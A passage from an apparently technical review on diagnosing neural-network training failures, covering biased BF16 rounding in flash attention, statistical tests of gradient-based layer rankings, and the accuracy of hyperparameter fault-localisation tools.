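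In the failing run, the spectral norm spiked in the attention weights of layer 2. This was only a lead, since the spike could have been damage from a fault elsewhere. Qiu and Yao therefore ran a sufficiency test, with flash attention in layer 2 alone, and a necessity test, with standard attention in layer 2 alone. Together with the original failure and the known workaround, these give all four combinations:

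| Layer 2 | Other 11 layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Flash | Loss explodes |
| Flash | Standard | Loss explodes |
| Standard | Flash | Trains |
| Standard | Standard | Trains |

Both tests were needed to isolate layer 2. Repairing that layer would have prevented the failure even if the failure also required flash attention in layer 7. If several layers could each cause the failure, using flash attention only in layer 2 would still have produced it. Together, the results show that, in this run, the failure depended on the kind of attention in layer 2 and not on the kind used elsewhere.

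Layer 2 was sufficient only with this network's weights, learning rate and data. To save time, Qiu and Yao identified failing configurations with an early-warning measure called spectral alignment, so some of their classifications may be based on that measure rather than on a completed run.

### From one layer to one product

Backpropagation through attention uses one number per token that Qiu and Yao call δ, which is different from the layer gradient δₗ used earlier. Write dX for the derivative of the loss with respect to X. Then:

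```
δ[T] = Σᵢ dO[T,i] · O[T,i]
dP = dO Vᵀ
dS = α P ⊙ (dP − δ)
dQ = dS K
```

In the third line, the program subtracts δ[T] from every entry in row T of dP. The subtraction is necessary because each row of P must add up to 1, so one attention weight can rise only if others fall. The correct amount to subtract is the average of the row's entries in dP, weighted by P. Since O = PV, the first line gives that average, and flash attention computes it this way because O is already in memory.

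Qiu and Yao tried several repairs to this calculation, and each one made training stable:

- They computed δ as the weighted average of dP directly, without using O.
- They recomputed O in FP32 during the backward pass.
- They computed O in FP32 during the forward pass and left the other operations in BF16.
- They computed O in high precision for only six of layer 2's twelve heads, the ones whose query weights had unusually large spectral norms.
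- They used FP32 only for the product of V with the attention weights before normalisation.

These repairs suggest that the failure comes from rounding errors in O that reach the gradient through δ. All five test only necessity, so the evidence for this cause within the layer is less complete than the evidence for the layer itself. Repairing the other six heads and checking that the failure remained would have been a useful control.

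### Why the errors accumulate

Let lp and hp mark the values of δ from low- and high-precision outputs. Everything else in the gradient is the same, so dP cancels when one version is subtracted from the other:

```
dQ_hp − dQ_lp = α [P ⊙ (dP − δ_hp)] K − α [P ⊙ (dP − δ_lp)] K
              = α [P ⊙ (δ_lp − δ_hp)] K
              = α diag(δ_lp − δ_hp) P K
```

The last line follows because scaling each row of P by its own number is the same as multiplying P by a diagonal matrix. Row T of PK is the average of the keys, weighted by token T's attention. The error in a token's query gradient therefore points along or against that token's average key, depending on the sign of the error in δ.

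The gradient of the query weights combines these errors with the layer's inputs, X:

```
error in the gradient of W_Q = α Σ_T (δ_lp − δ_hp)[T] · (PK)[T]ᵀ X[T]
```

Each term is a number times a rank-one matrix, which responds to only one input direction. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were very similar, even for distant tokens and different training steps. If the matrices had differed from token to token, the terms would mostly have cancelled. The similarity let Qiu and Yao approximate all the matrices by one low-rank matrix R, so that the total error is R times the sum of the errors in δ.

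That sum was consistently positive over the hundred steps examined, which came shortly before the explosion. The low-precision gradient was therefore too low along R. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so every step added too much of R to the weights.

Rounding errors that share a sign accumulate much faster than errors with random signs. If rounding adds 0.01 to the weights along R at each step, the total after 1,000 steps is 10. If the sign were random, the total would typically be about 0.3. Gradient clipping doesn't remove this bias, because it changes only the gradient's length.

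### Why the rounding errors share a sign

Before applying the exponential function, a program subtracts the highest score in each row to avoid overflow. The token with the highest score therefore has a weight of exactly 1 before normalisation. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both have a weight of 1, and the sum for each entry in that row of O contains two values at full size, plus many others multiplied by weights close to zero.

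*Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors* (Su Jianlin, 苏剑林, 2025) explains why this combination is a problem. Adding two BF16 numbers of similar size and the same sign often gives a result exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The standard rule rounds such ties to the number whose last binary digit is zero, so about half go up and half go down, and the errors cancel on average. But adding a tiny third number of the same sign pushes every tie past the halfway point, so they all round away from zero.

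Between 4 and 8, BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. The table shows two sums that fall halfway between neighbours, with and without a tiny extra term of −0.0009:

| Exact sum of two large terms | Rounded | Error | Rounded with the extra term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.703125 | −4.6875 | +0.0156 | −4.71875 | −0.0147 |
| −4.734375 | −4.75 | −0.0156 | −4.75 | −0.0147 |

The extra term makes both errors negative, whereas they would otherwise average zero. If the two large terms add up to a number that BF16 can represent exactly, rounding only drops the extra term, and the resulting error of +0.0009 is too small to offset the negative ones.

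Qiu and Yao found that the values in one important feature of the failing head were mostly negative, so rounding errors made O too negative there. The derivative dO was also negative in that feature, so multiplying it by the negative error in O produced a positive error in δ. Positive errors in δ pushed the weights along R.

### A change that affects only the rounding

Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the result of the softmax, as with the logits in the output head. Qiu and Yao used this freedom to prevent weights of exactly 1. When a row's highest score is positive and occurs more than once, their version subtracts a multiple of that score, usually twice its value. If two tokens tie at a score of 3, for example, subtracting 6 gives each a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05, instead of 1. When the tied scores are negative, their version subtracts nothing, and the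 weights are again below 1.

With this change, the GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion, both with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser. A larger GPT-2 model trained stably for 100,000 steps with AdamW. This is strong evidence that the explosion would not have happened without rounding, because the change would have no effect in exact arithmetic.

The successful runs are weaker evidence for the exact rounding mechanism, because they are compatible with two explanations. Qiu and Yao propose that multiplying by weights below 1 varies the low-order digits of the products, so their rounding errors no longer share a sign. Su instead suggests that the larger subtraction makes the tiny terms underflow to zero, which lets the tie-breaking rule work again.

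### Whether "layer 2" generalises

Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on two kinds of Nvidia processor and on Huawei's Ascend 910B, so the failure is not specific to one chip. They also found similar rank-one matrices and tied maximum scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, but caution that this doesn't mean the model would fail in BF16. They say their analysis covers only one failure in GPT-2, and leave other architectures, larger scales and formats such as FP8 for further work.

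There is some evidence that layer 2 is vulnerable. Su reports that attention problems in Kimi K2, a large language model that Su helped train, appeared in layers 2 to 4. The first layer may have been unaffected because it receives token embeddings directly, and their values may be less likely to share a sign. But this doesn't explain why later layers were also unaffected, or why attention scores explode more readily with Muon than with Adam. Su concludes that precision is probably only one of several factors.

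In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in different layers. They trained a 24-layer model with 450 million parameters using FlashAttention-3, a later version of the algorithm. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold and the loss drifted upwards. The abnormal scores were in layers 5 and 11, counting from zero.

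To check whether these layers were responsible, they took a checkpoint and changed only the backward pass of attention in the two layers. The attention outputs and the loss stayed identical down to the last bit, so any difference in the gradient had to come from the backward calculation:

| Backward pass in the two layers | Median gradient norm of the whole model |
|---|---|
| Original | 5,354 |
| Accurate O for the first token only | 5,354 |
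| Accurate O for all tokens | 19.7 |
| FP32 throughout | 18.2 |

They tested the first token separately because it can attend only to itself, so its correct output is known exactly and an error there is easy to detect. Correcting that error did not change the gradient norm.

The experiment also confirmed Qiu and Yao's formula for the error in the query gradient. At the later of two checkpoints, the formula accounted for about 98% of the error in layer 11 across 127 documents. But the rounding error in O had a different origin. FlashAttention-3 scales the scores and subtracts the maximum in a single instruction, so the highest score does not always become exactly zero.

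Chen, Dong and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with different versions of the attention arithmetic, using the same seed and data order:

| Attention arithmetic | Final loss | Typical score in layer 11 after 33.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 51,057 |
| Subtraction before scaling | 1.679 | 49,158 |
| Same, with the backward pass also corrected | 1.665 | 7 |
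| FP32 attention | 1.665 | 7 |

Correcting the order of operations in the forward pass was enough to prevent the thousandfold growth in the gradient, but this stability did not mean the layer was fully repaired. On inputs saved from the original run, the median error in the query gradient was still 219% of the gradient's size, and the attention scores still grew to tens of thousands during the repaired run.

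The remaining error comes from rounding dS. Each exact row of dS adds up to zero, so any component shared by all the keys cancels out of the query gradient. After rounding to BF16, the row may no longer add up to zero, which leaves part of the average key in the gradient. In one example, the four entries of a row are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029. All four keys have a first coordinate of 65,536, and α is ⅛. The first coordinate of the query gradient should be zero but comes out as −24.

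This leak points along the average key, as the error from δ does. Qiu and Yao's explanation of the direction in which errors accumulate therefore seems to apply more widely than their explanation of the errors' source. Their repairs to O could not remove the second error, because it arises after the forward pass. Kimi K3, a 2026 language model, keeps its attention output in FP32 during training, which also addresses only the errors in O.

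Qiu and Yao's fix failed in the 450-million-parameter model. With their released code, the loss stalled near 2.3, and the researchers stopped the run after 13.2 billion tokens. The scores had grown so large that subtracting twice the maximum left weights too small for the program to handle. This failure shows that whether the fix works depends on the size of the scores, but it doesn't undermine the diagnosis for GPT-2.

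### Layer 2 as cause or as location

In Qiu and Yao's original run, all twelve layers used the same flawed arithmetic, but the conditions that made it harmful arose in layer 2. That layer's weights and inputs produced tied scores, values of the same sign and similar rank-one matrices. Using standard attention in layer 2 was enough to keep this run from failing, but another model might need the same repair in a different layer.

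*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) provides further evidence that the spectral norm can show where damage builds up without showing where it began. Its experiments rounded selected gradients to a coarse grid. Rounding only the query-key gradient drove the spectral norm of the query weights to 292 and 205 in two runs, compared with 24 and 26 when the model also used QK-Norm. In a larger set of runs, which rounded weight gradients at four sites, three of them outside the query-key calculation, 11 of 12 runs collapsed, compared with none of four with QK-Norm. An engineer who saw only the large spectral norm in the query weights could easily miss the other three sites.

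The same experiments suggest that rounding errors need not be biased to cause this sort of collapse. Su had suggested stochastic rounding as the ideal cure, because it rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average error zero. But in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, the spectral norm grew uncontrollably with both stochastic and ordinary rounding. The injected errors were much coarser than those of BF16, so the result doesn't refute Qiu and Yao's explanation of the GPT-2 failure.

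Su also questions whether biased rounding causes collapse or results from it. The bias arises only when attention concentrates on a few tokens, but in a small model that was training normally, the most-attended token received less than 20% of the attention on average. Extreme concentration might therefore mean that the model was already failing, in which case the fix would come too late to restore normal training.

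After 33.6 billion tokens of training the 450-million-parameter model with the original FlashAttention-3, 99.4% of the rows in layer 11 put more than 99.9% of their attention on one token, compared with none when the backward pass was accurate. Only the attention arithmetic differed between the runs, so the gradient errors caused the extreme concentration in this model, although the comparison used a single seed. Larger scores and keys then amplified the errors, so the concentration both resulted from the errors and added to them.

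An attention layer whose outputs are accurate can still cause training to fail, because its gradients may be wrong. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) compared the outputs of flash attention and standard attention on the same inputs. In one document that Chen, Dong and colleagues later examined, the output of layer 11 was wrong by only 0.2%, but the layer's query gradient was about a hundred times too large.

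An unstable run with BF16 attention doesn't necessarily have this fault. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained ordinary 12-layer transformers from three random seeds at four times their base learning rate. All three became unstable, with gradient norms peaking between 2,152 and 4,914. At the highest peak, recomputing the attention gradients in FP32 changed the norm only from 4,914 to 4,989, so rounding in the attention layers was not responsible for its size. An engineer can make the same check on a saved checkpoint before rerunning the training, but an inaccurate gradient at one checkpoint doesn't prove that correcting it earlier would have prevented the failure.

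## A layer ranking tested against every alternative

Qiu and Yao confirmed their suspicion of layer 2 by changing the attention arithmetic in that layer and, separately, in the other eleven. Picking the layers with the largest gradient norms takes much less compute. In 2026, a researcher reported that this method could be used to choose which layers of an image classifier to retrain, but withdrew the claim after retraining every possible choice of layers.

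The classifier had trained normally, so this case concerns a finished network's errors rather than a training failure. It is still relevant to diagnosing training because engineers also suspect a layer when they see an unusual gradient there after a failed run. They can seldom test every alternative, since each one takes another training run. This network had only seven groups of layers, and each retraining took 30 passes through the data, so the researcher could try every combination of three groups.

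### From gradients to faulty weights

Suppose one layer's weights move a very short distance ε while the others stay still. The largest possible fall in the loss is:

```
fall in loss ≈ ε ‖gₗ‖
```

Here gₗ is the gradient for layer l. If its norm is large on misclassified images, a small change to the layer could do a lot to correct them. A large norm doesn't show that the layer caused the errors, and the first-order estimate becomes unreliable for larger changes, as it does in loss change allocation.

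Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used such gradients to look for the individual filters behind an error, a method they call parameter-space saliency. They averaged the absolute derivatives within each filter and compared the result with the same filter's values on other images:

```
saliency of filter k = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ
```

sₖ is the filter's average for one image, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that average over a validation set. The comparison matters because filters in early layers have larger gradients on nearly all images. After the adjustment, misclassified images had their highest values in the deeper layers.

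When Levin and colleagues switched off the 100 most salient filters for each misclassified ImageNet photograph, the network's confidence in the wrong class fell by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. They also updated a few filters with one training step on a single misclassified image. Updating the most salient filters corrected more of the similar errors in a separate test set than updating random ones. This is good evidence that the adjusted gradients carry information about errors. But if the random filters came from all over the network, part of the advantage may come from choosing the right layers rather than the right filters within them.

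Surgical fine-tuning retrains one part of a network and freezes the rest. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested retraining each block in turn on seven tasks where the data had changed since training, with three seeds each. The best block beat retraining the whole network on all seven, but which block was best depended on the type of change. The first block worked best for corrupted images, and the last layer worked best for changes in how features related to labels.

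To avoid trying every block, Lee and colleagues also set each layer's learning rate in proportion to its gradient norm divided by its weight norm. This method did at least as well as ordinary retraining, but fell short of the best block on six of the seven tasks. When they reversed the order of the CIFAR-10 labels, for example, the method reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the best block.

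They then planted faults by adding noise to one part of a trained network, and retrained each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent:

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
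| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

The gradient-based method gave the damaged part the highest learning rates, so relative gradient norms can locate a large fault confined to one place. But when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the third block worked just as well as retraining the last layer. The third block supplies the last layer's input, so it can probably learn to compensate for the damaged weights. Fixing a network by retraining one part therefore doesn't prove that the damage was in that part.

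### The original claim

The 2026 case used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. It misclassified 453 of the 10,000 test images. The researcher computed gradient norms on those images for seven groups of layers. The weight counts below are those of the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

| Group | Gradient norm | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| layer3 (third residual stage) | 10.56 | 2,099,712 |
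| conv1 (first convolution) | 9.14 | 1,728 |
| layer2 (second residual stage) | 8.58 | 525,568 |
| layer1 (first residual stage) | 7.43 | 147,968 |
| layer4 (fourth residual stage) | 7.38 | 8,393,728 |
| bn1 (first batch normalisation) | 4.99 | 128 |
| fc (final classifier) | 0.86 | 5,130 |

The researcher flagged layer3, conv1 and layer2, the three groups above the median. They also attributed common mistakes to specific groups, such as confusion between cats and dogs to layer3, and horses mistaken for birds to conv1 picking up green backgrounds. The retraining did not test these explanations, though they sound reasonable.

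Retraining the three flagged groups for 30 passes, with the other four frozen, corrected 55 errors and introduced 49 new ones, a net gain of 6. A later comparison gave 62 corrections and 55 new errors, a net gain of 7. The corrections alone would have been poor evidence, because a misclassified image can only stay wrong or improve, and almost any change to the weights will correct a few.

The most convincing evidence seemed to come from a second network, which was trained with Adam and made 647 errors. Its three largest gradient norms belonged to the same three groups. Two random choices of three groups from seven would match only one time in 35, and the researcher concluded that the method had found weaknesses in the architecture that did not depend on the optimiser.

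The agreement shows that the ranking is repeatable, but not that it is correct. Both networks had the same layers in the same order, and these affect gradient norms whether or not an image is misclassified. Ranking the groups on correctly classified images would have been a useful check. If the same three had ranked highest, the ranking would have had little to do with errors. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, argues more generally that checking one attribution method against another is circular, because it measures only whether they agree. In the Adam network, retraining the flagged groups corrected 146 errors but introduced 148.

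### All 35 combinations

The researcher next retrained all 35 combinations of three groups with the same procedure. Retraining the best combination reduced errors by 18, retraining the worst increased them by 20, and the flagged combination ranked 11th.

If someone had picked three groups blindly, the chance of doing at least as well would have been 11/35, or 0.31. That is the exact p-value, with no assumption about how the results are distributed. The average blind pick also did some good. The 15 combinations that included layer3 reduced errors by 6.2 on average, and the 20 without it increased them by 1.4, so the overall mean is:

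```
(15 × 6.2 + 20 × (−1.4)) / 35 ≈ +1.9
```

Against this baseline, the flagged combination's original gain of 6 or 7 shrinks to an advantage of 4 or 5 errors in 10,000 images.

The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Second place would have given a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057, so only the best combination could have passed the usual 0.05 threshold. The test does refute the claim that the ranking identified the best layers to retrain.

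The researcher had compared the flagged groups with only a few random ones, and later blamed that comparison for the mistaken claim. This mistake is easy to make because a combination ranked 11th has about a one-in-three chance of beating three random alternatives, and a 15% chance of beating five.

### What survives

The researcher kept two weaker findings, that combinations containing the top-ranked group did better on average and that the most harmful combinations involved groups at the bottom of the ranking. They concluded that gradient norms on errors indicate which layers to leave alone, not which to repair.

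Both findings rest on small effects. The best combination changed accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while the researcher estimated that accuracy ordinarily varies by 0.2 to 0.3 points between seeds. The first retraining of the flagged groups changed whether the network was right on 104 images. If each change had been equally likely to fix or introduce an error, the net result would typically have varied by about √104, or 10 errors. Retraining bn1, layer2 and layer3 corrected a net 22 errors in the earlier comparison and 9 in the exhaustive test. That difference of 13 is larger than the flagged combination's advantage over a blind pick.

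Chance could even account for the full range of results. If 35 results varied randomly by about 10 errors, the best and worst would usually lie about 21 errors on either side of the mean, at roughly +23 and −20. The actual extremes were +18 and −20. This calculation is rough because it assumes that every combination changed a similar number of images and that these changes were independent.

The benefit of including layer3 is harder to dismiss, because the gap of 7.6 errors between the two group means is a little over twice its standard error by the same rough calculation. But with one network and one top-ranked group, we can't tell whether layer3 helped because of its gradient norm or something else, such as its size or its place in the middle of the network.

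The group bn1 ranked sixth of seven, yet it appeared in all three of the best combinations, so a low norm can't be a reliable sign that retraining a group will do harm. This doesn't establish that bn1 is the group to retrain, because if the order of the 35 combinations were random, some group would appear in all three of the best about 45% of the time. The researcher also noticed the apparent link between low norm and harm in the same results that had refuted the first claim, so it needs a test on a new network.

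The ranking depends on comparing gradient norms without adjusting for group size, which is hard to defend. A group with more weights has more terms in its norm, and layer4 has about 65,000 times as many weights as bn1. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights gives the typical size of a single derivative, which is about 0.44 for bn1 and 0.007 for layer3. On this measure bn1 comes first, conv1 second and layer3 sixth. Neither ranking is obviously right, but because adjusting for size nearly reverses the order, the ranking does not yet give a diagnosis of the layers.

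The researcher also used the same test images to choose the groups and to score the retraining, which can favour groups that happen to suit those images. Levin and colleagues avoided this by measuring the effect on related errors in a separate collection. The retraining had little training error to correct, because the training loss was 0.0018 after the first pass and the network already fit nearly all of its training images. The updates did not use the gradients on the test errors.

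### What to compare a layer with

A claim about a layer needs a null distribution, the range of results from choices made without the diagnostic. In a small network, engineers can retrain every alternative. There are over 600 million ways to choose 16 layers from 32, so in larger networks they have to sample. If k of n random choices do at least as well as the chosen layers, then:

```
p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)
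```

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random choices of layers. These choices should contain the same number of layers, and preferably a similar number of weights, since retraining more weights can change more of the network's behaviour.

Trying all 35 combinations once measures the alternatives, but not how much each result would change on a rerun. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would measure that variation, and averaging the results would reduce it. If each retraining varies by about 10 errors, the average of 25 varies by about 2, which is roughly the precision needed to distinguish a gain of 6 from an average gain of 1.9.

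In a failed training run, the equivalent test is to apply the same repair to other layers. A model with 12 layers has only 12 single-layer choices, so even the best one has a p-value of 1/12. The size of the effect therefore matters more than the rank, and in Qiu and Yao's tests of layer 2 the difference was large.

The alternatives must also get an equally good repair. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined a method for making a language model more truthful. The method chose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads by how well a simple classifier could distinguish true from false answers using each head's output. Adding a correction to those heads worked much better than adding one to random heads, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. But the method calculated the correction from the same outputs it had used to choose the heads, which put the random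 heads at a disadvantage.

Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best correction for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the chosen one, which did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five of them did as well as full fine-tuning. A chosen location can therefore beat random ones with a tiny p-value because the repair being tested happens to suit it.

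Even correctly locating a fault may not show how best to repair it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) planted information at a known place in a language model and located it accurately, but the location did not predict which weights were best to change to remove it. The planted noise in Lee and colleagues' last layer was a milder case, since changing either of two different parts could repair it equally well. The 35 combinations therefore test where retraining helps, but they don't settle where the errors arose, which only a planted fault could establish independently.

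### Whether recent studies make the comparison

Layer rankings remain common in fine-tuning, where retraining fewer layers saves time and memory. Researchers use these rankings to find layers worth adapting rather than broken ones, but the rankings need the same comparison.

Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured gradient norms on five batches, then fine-tuned only the half of the layers with the largest norms. Across ten language models with three seeds each, this cut training time by 23% on average, with broadly similar benchmark scores. Saket compared this only with adapting every layer. Any other half would have removed the same number of adapters, so neither the time saved nor the similar scores show that gradient norm was a good basis for choosing layers. Like the ResNet-18 ranking, this one was not adjusted for layer size, though the repeated blocks of a language model are usually much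 closer in size. *GRASS* (2026) also ranks layers by their average gradient norm, but updates the ranking during training because the important layers can change.

*GEM* (2025) compares its layer scores with an equal allocation to all layers and with simplified versions of the scores. These comparisons show that an uneven allocation can help, but a random uneven allocation would test the scores themselves better. Comparing with both equal and random allocations is useful because, in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, importance scores did better than random ranks but worse than equal ones.

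Some studies do compare against random choices. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that random layers trailed its selection method by 0.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.64 on CIFAR-100. Random selection had standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.21, so the CIFAR-100 gap in particular is much larger than the variation between runs. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) ranks layers by gradient norm relative to weight norm, then compares ways of choosing channels within the selected layers. Choosing channels by raw gradient norm beat both random choice and relative norms when 20 to 40 layers were available, suggesting that the better measure depends on the setting.

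Exhaustive tests are rarer. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on all 220 combinations of three layers from BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, to see how their selection method compared. Their method chooses which layers' outputs to use rather than which layers to retrain. Testing every combination therefore takes much less compute, because the program can compute each layer's output once and reuse it. Retraining would need a separate run for each combination, since each one changes the network itself.

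## Blaming a hyperparameter

Engineers fix most failed runs by changing a setting, such as the learning rate or the loss function, so if a diagnosis identifies only a layer, they still have to work out which setting to change. Software engineers have built tools that try to identify the setting. They call this fault localisation, the usual term for finding the faulty part of a program. This is hard because a setting is often wrong only in combination with others, so a learning rate of 3.0 can stop one network from training but work for another.

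### From readings to a named fault

The simplest tools compare a run's readings with fixed rules. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, look mainly for numerical errors such as NaN, and report the layer where the first one appears and whether it arose in the forward or the backward pass. DeepDiagnosis, the later tool by Wardat and colleagues, uses a decision tree with 24 rules to turn each symptom it detects into a suggested change. Its thresholds include these:

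- A ReLU layer is dead if more than 70% of its units output zero.
- A sigmoid or tanh layer is saturated if more than half of its units receive inputs beyond ±5.
- A gradient has vanished if its average absolute value is below 10⁻⁷.
- The learning rate is probably too low if the norm of a layer's gradient is less than a thousandth of the norm of its weights, and too high if it is more.

The approach works well when a symptom has one obvious cause. One programmer had applied softmax to a network's single output, which made the output always 1, so the network couldn't learn. DeepDiagnosis reported an error in the gradient of layer 7 and correctly advised changing the activation function at layer 8.

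The learning-rate rule is less convincing. Its ratio contains the gradient but not the learning rate, so on the first step it is the same at a learning rate of 0.1 as at 0.0001. The rule would also raise false alarms in language models. Glentis and colleagues successfully trained a transformer with Adam, but its gradients were so small relative to its weights that the rule would have flagged the learning rate as too low. When a symptom has several possible causes, DeepDiagnosis checks the most common one first, so its diagnosis partly reflects which mistakes other programmers tend to make.

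*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two more rule-based tools, UMLAUT and NeuraLint. UMLAUT has ten rules, taken from sources such as textbooks, courses and blogs, and applies some to the program and others to the training run. NeuraLint converts the program into a graph and checks it against 23 rules, without training the network. One rule forbids giving every weight in a layer the same starting value, because units that start out identical receive identical updates. NeuraLint takes about nine seconds, but it accepts optimisers only with their default settings, so it can't find a wrong learning rate.

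DeepFD learns from examples instead. Its developers injected up to five faults into each of a set of working programs: a wrong loss function, optimiser, learning rate, activation function or number of epochs (passes through the training data). They trained the resulting networks and summarised each run in 160 statistics. They then trained three classifiers to detect the five faults from these statistics, and DeepFD reports every fault that at least one classifier detects.

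*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah et al., 2025) presents DEFault, which extends this approach to seven groups of faults. Its data come from 14,652 variants of real programs. One classifier labels a run as faulty or not, and seven more each detect one group of faults. If the fault is in the layers, DEFault also examines features of the code, such as the number of softmax functions, and ranks them by how much they contributed to a classifier's output. The ranking explains why the classifier flagged the program, which may differ from why training failed.

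### One faulty network, step by step

A programmer asked on Stack Overflow about a network for recognising handwritten digits. It had a layer of 30 units followed by a layer of 10, and all its initial weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The programmer trained it with a squared-error loss, minibatches of 10 images and SGD at a learning rate of 3.0, but had left out the activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

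For each minibatch, DeepLocalize does the following:

1. In the forward pass, it checks the mean of each layer's values before and after the activation function.
2. It checks whether the loss or accuracy has become NaN or infinite, and whether both have stopped improving.
3. In the backward pass, it goes from the last layer to the first, checking the mean of each layer's weight gradient and then of its weights.

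A mean fails the check if it is NaN or infinite, has been zero in more than a quarter of the steps, or hasn't changed for 50 steps. The first failure ends training and determines the report.

On the first minibatch, every value is finite. If the pixels lie between 0 and 1, the hidden units have values of around 9 and the outputs are around 50, when they should be 0 or 1. DeepLocalize has no rule against values that are merely far too large. The update then makes them much larger. With h for the outputs of the hidden layer, the curvature of the loss for the second layer's weights on a single image is:

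```
λ = (2/10) ‖h‖² ≈ 0.2 × 2,700 = 540
stability limit = 2/η = 2/3 ≈ 0.67
```

Averaging over ten different images lowers the curvature somewhat, but it is still hundreds of times above the limit. Each step therefore overshoots by far, and the numbers soon overflow.

DeepLocalize stopped the run after about two seconds and reported an error in the backward pass at layer 2. It reported layer 2 partly because it checks that layer before layer 1 in the backward pass. The programmer would still have had to work out which setting to change.

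Wardat and colleagues repair the network by adding a sigmoid to the first layer and a softmax to the second, and by replacing the squared error with cross-entropy. Accuracy rises to 96% with the learning rate still at 3.0. The sigmoid keeps every hidden value below 1, so ‖h‖² is at most 30 instead of about 2,700, which makes much larger steps safe.

Humbatova and colleagues used the same program in their comparison, and they list three faults: the activation functions, the loss function and the learning rate. The two accounts are compatible, since 3.0 is far too high for the original network and acceptable for the repaired one. The four tools in the comparison gave four different answers:

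| Tool | Settings it named |
|---|---|
| DeepFD | Optimiser |
| DeepDiagnosis | Activation function of layer 2 |
| NeuraLint | Activation function of layer 1, starting biases of both layers |
| UMLAUT | Activation functions of both layers, learning rate |

### How often the tools are right

The comparison covered 22 faulty networks. To make 13 of them, a program injected a single fault into a working classifier of digits, photographs or news stories. The other nine had real faults from a collection of 58 that DeepFD's developers had gathered from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Only these nine passed a check that the program matched the original report, the fault appeared when it ran, and the published repair made a significant difference. Any evaluation that uses the whole collection therefore includes dozens of faults or repairs that the researchers couldn't reproduce.

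Humbatova and colleagues scored each tool on recall, the share of the true faults that it named, and precision, the share of the faults it named that were true. They ran DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT 20 times on each network, and the answers never changed. DeepFD trains the network 20 times for a single diagnosis, and NeuraLint's rules involve no randomness. The tools were therefore consistent, but they were not very accurate. The last two columns of the table give the scores after the researchers accepted other repairs that worked equally well:

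| Tool | Recall, known repair | Precision, known repair | Recall, any repair | Precision, any repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

When the tools' diagnoses were compared with the known repairs, the best recall was 0.31, from DeepFD, and the best precision was 0.23. DeepFD's lead in recall depends on a lenient rule that gave it credit in two cases for naming the activation function, although it never identifies which layer has the wrong one. If those cases count as misses, its recall drops to 0.21. The tools' developers had reported better results on their own test sets. For example, Wardat and colleagues found that DeepDiagnosis identified the right change for 28 of 53 real programs.

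The precision scores for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis are too high because Humbatova and colleagues left the tools' advice to change the last activation function to a softmax out of the scoring. UMLAUT gave this advice for 20 of the 22 networks and DeepDiagnosis for 15, but the last layer already had a softmax in 73% and 67% of these cases, respectively.

A tool should at least do better than an answer that ignores the network. One such answer is to name all five faults that DeepFD can report, every time, without specifying a layer. Based on the published list of faults, this answer would have a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.25 against the known repairs, both higher than those of any of the four tools.

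DeepFD's individual answers also look much like guesses. It can recognise five kinds of fault, and nine of the artificial faults were of these kinds. For those nine, it named three kinds on average and included the right one four times. Naming the same number at random would have included the right one 5.4 times on average. The sample is too small to show that DeepFD is worse than chance, but there is no sign that it is better.

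### Repairs that work equally well

A tool may identify a change that would repair the network but differs from the known repair. To allow for this, Humbatova and colleagues searched for equivalent repairs. Starting from the faulty network, their program changes one hyperparameter at a time and trains each variant ten times. It keeps variants that perform at least as well as the network they came from and uses the five best as starting points for further changes. A variant counts as an equivalent repair if its average performance is at least as good as the known repair's.

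With 48 hours for each fault, the search found an average of 69 equivalent repairs per artificial fault and 28 per real one. The numbers ranged from 291 for one digit classifier to none for four of the 22 networks.

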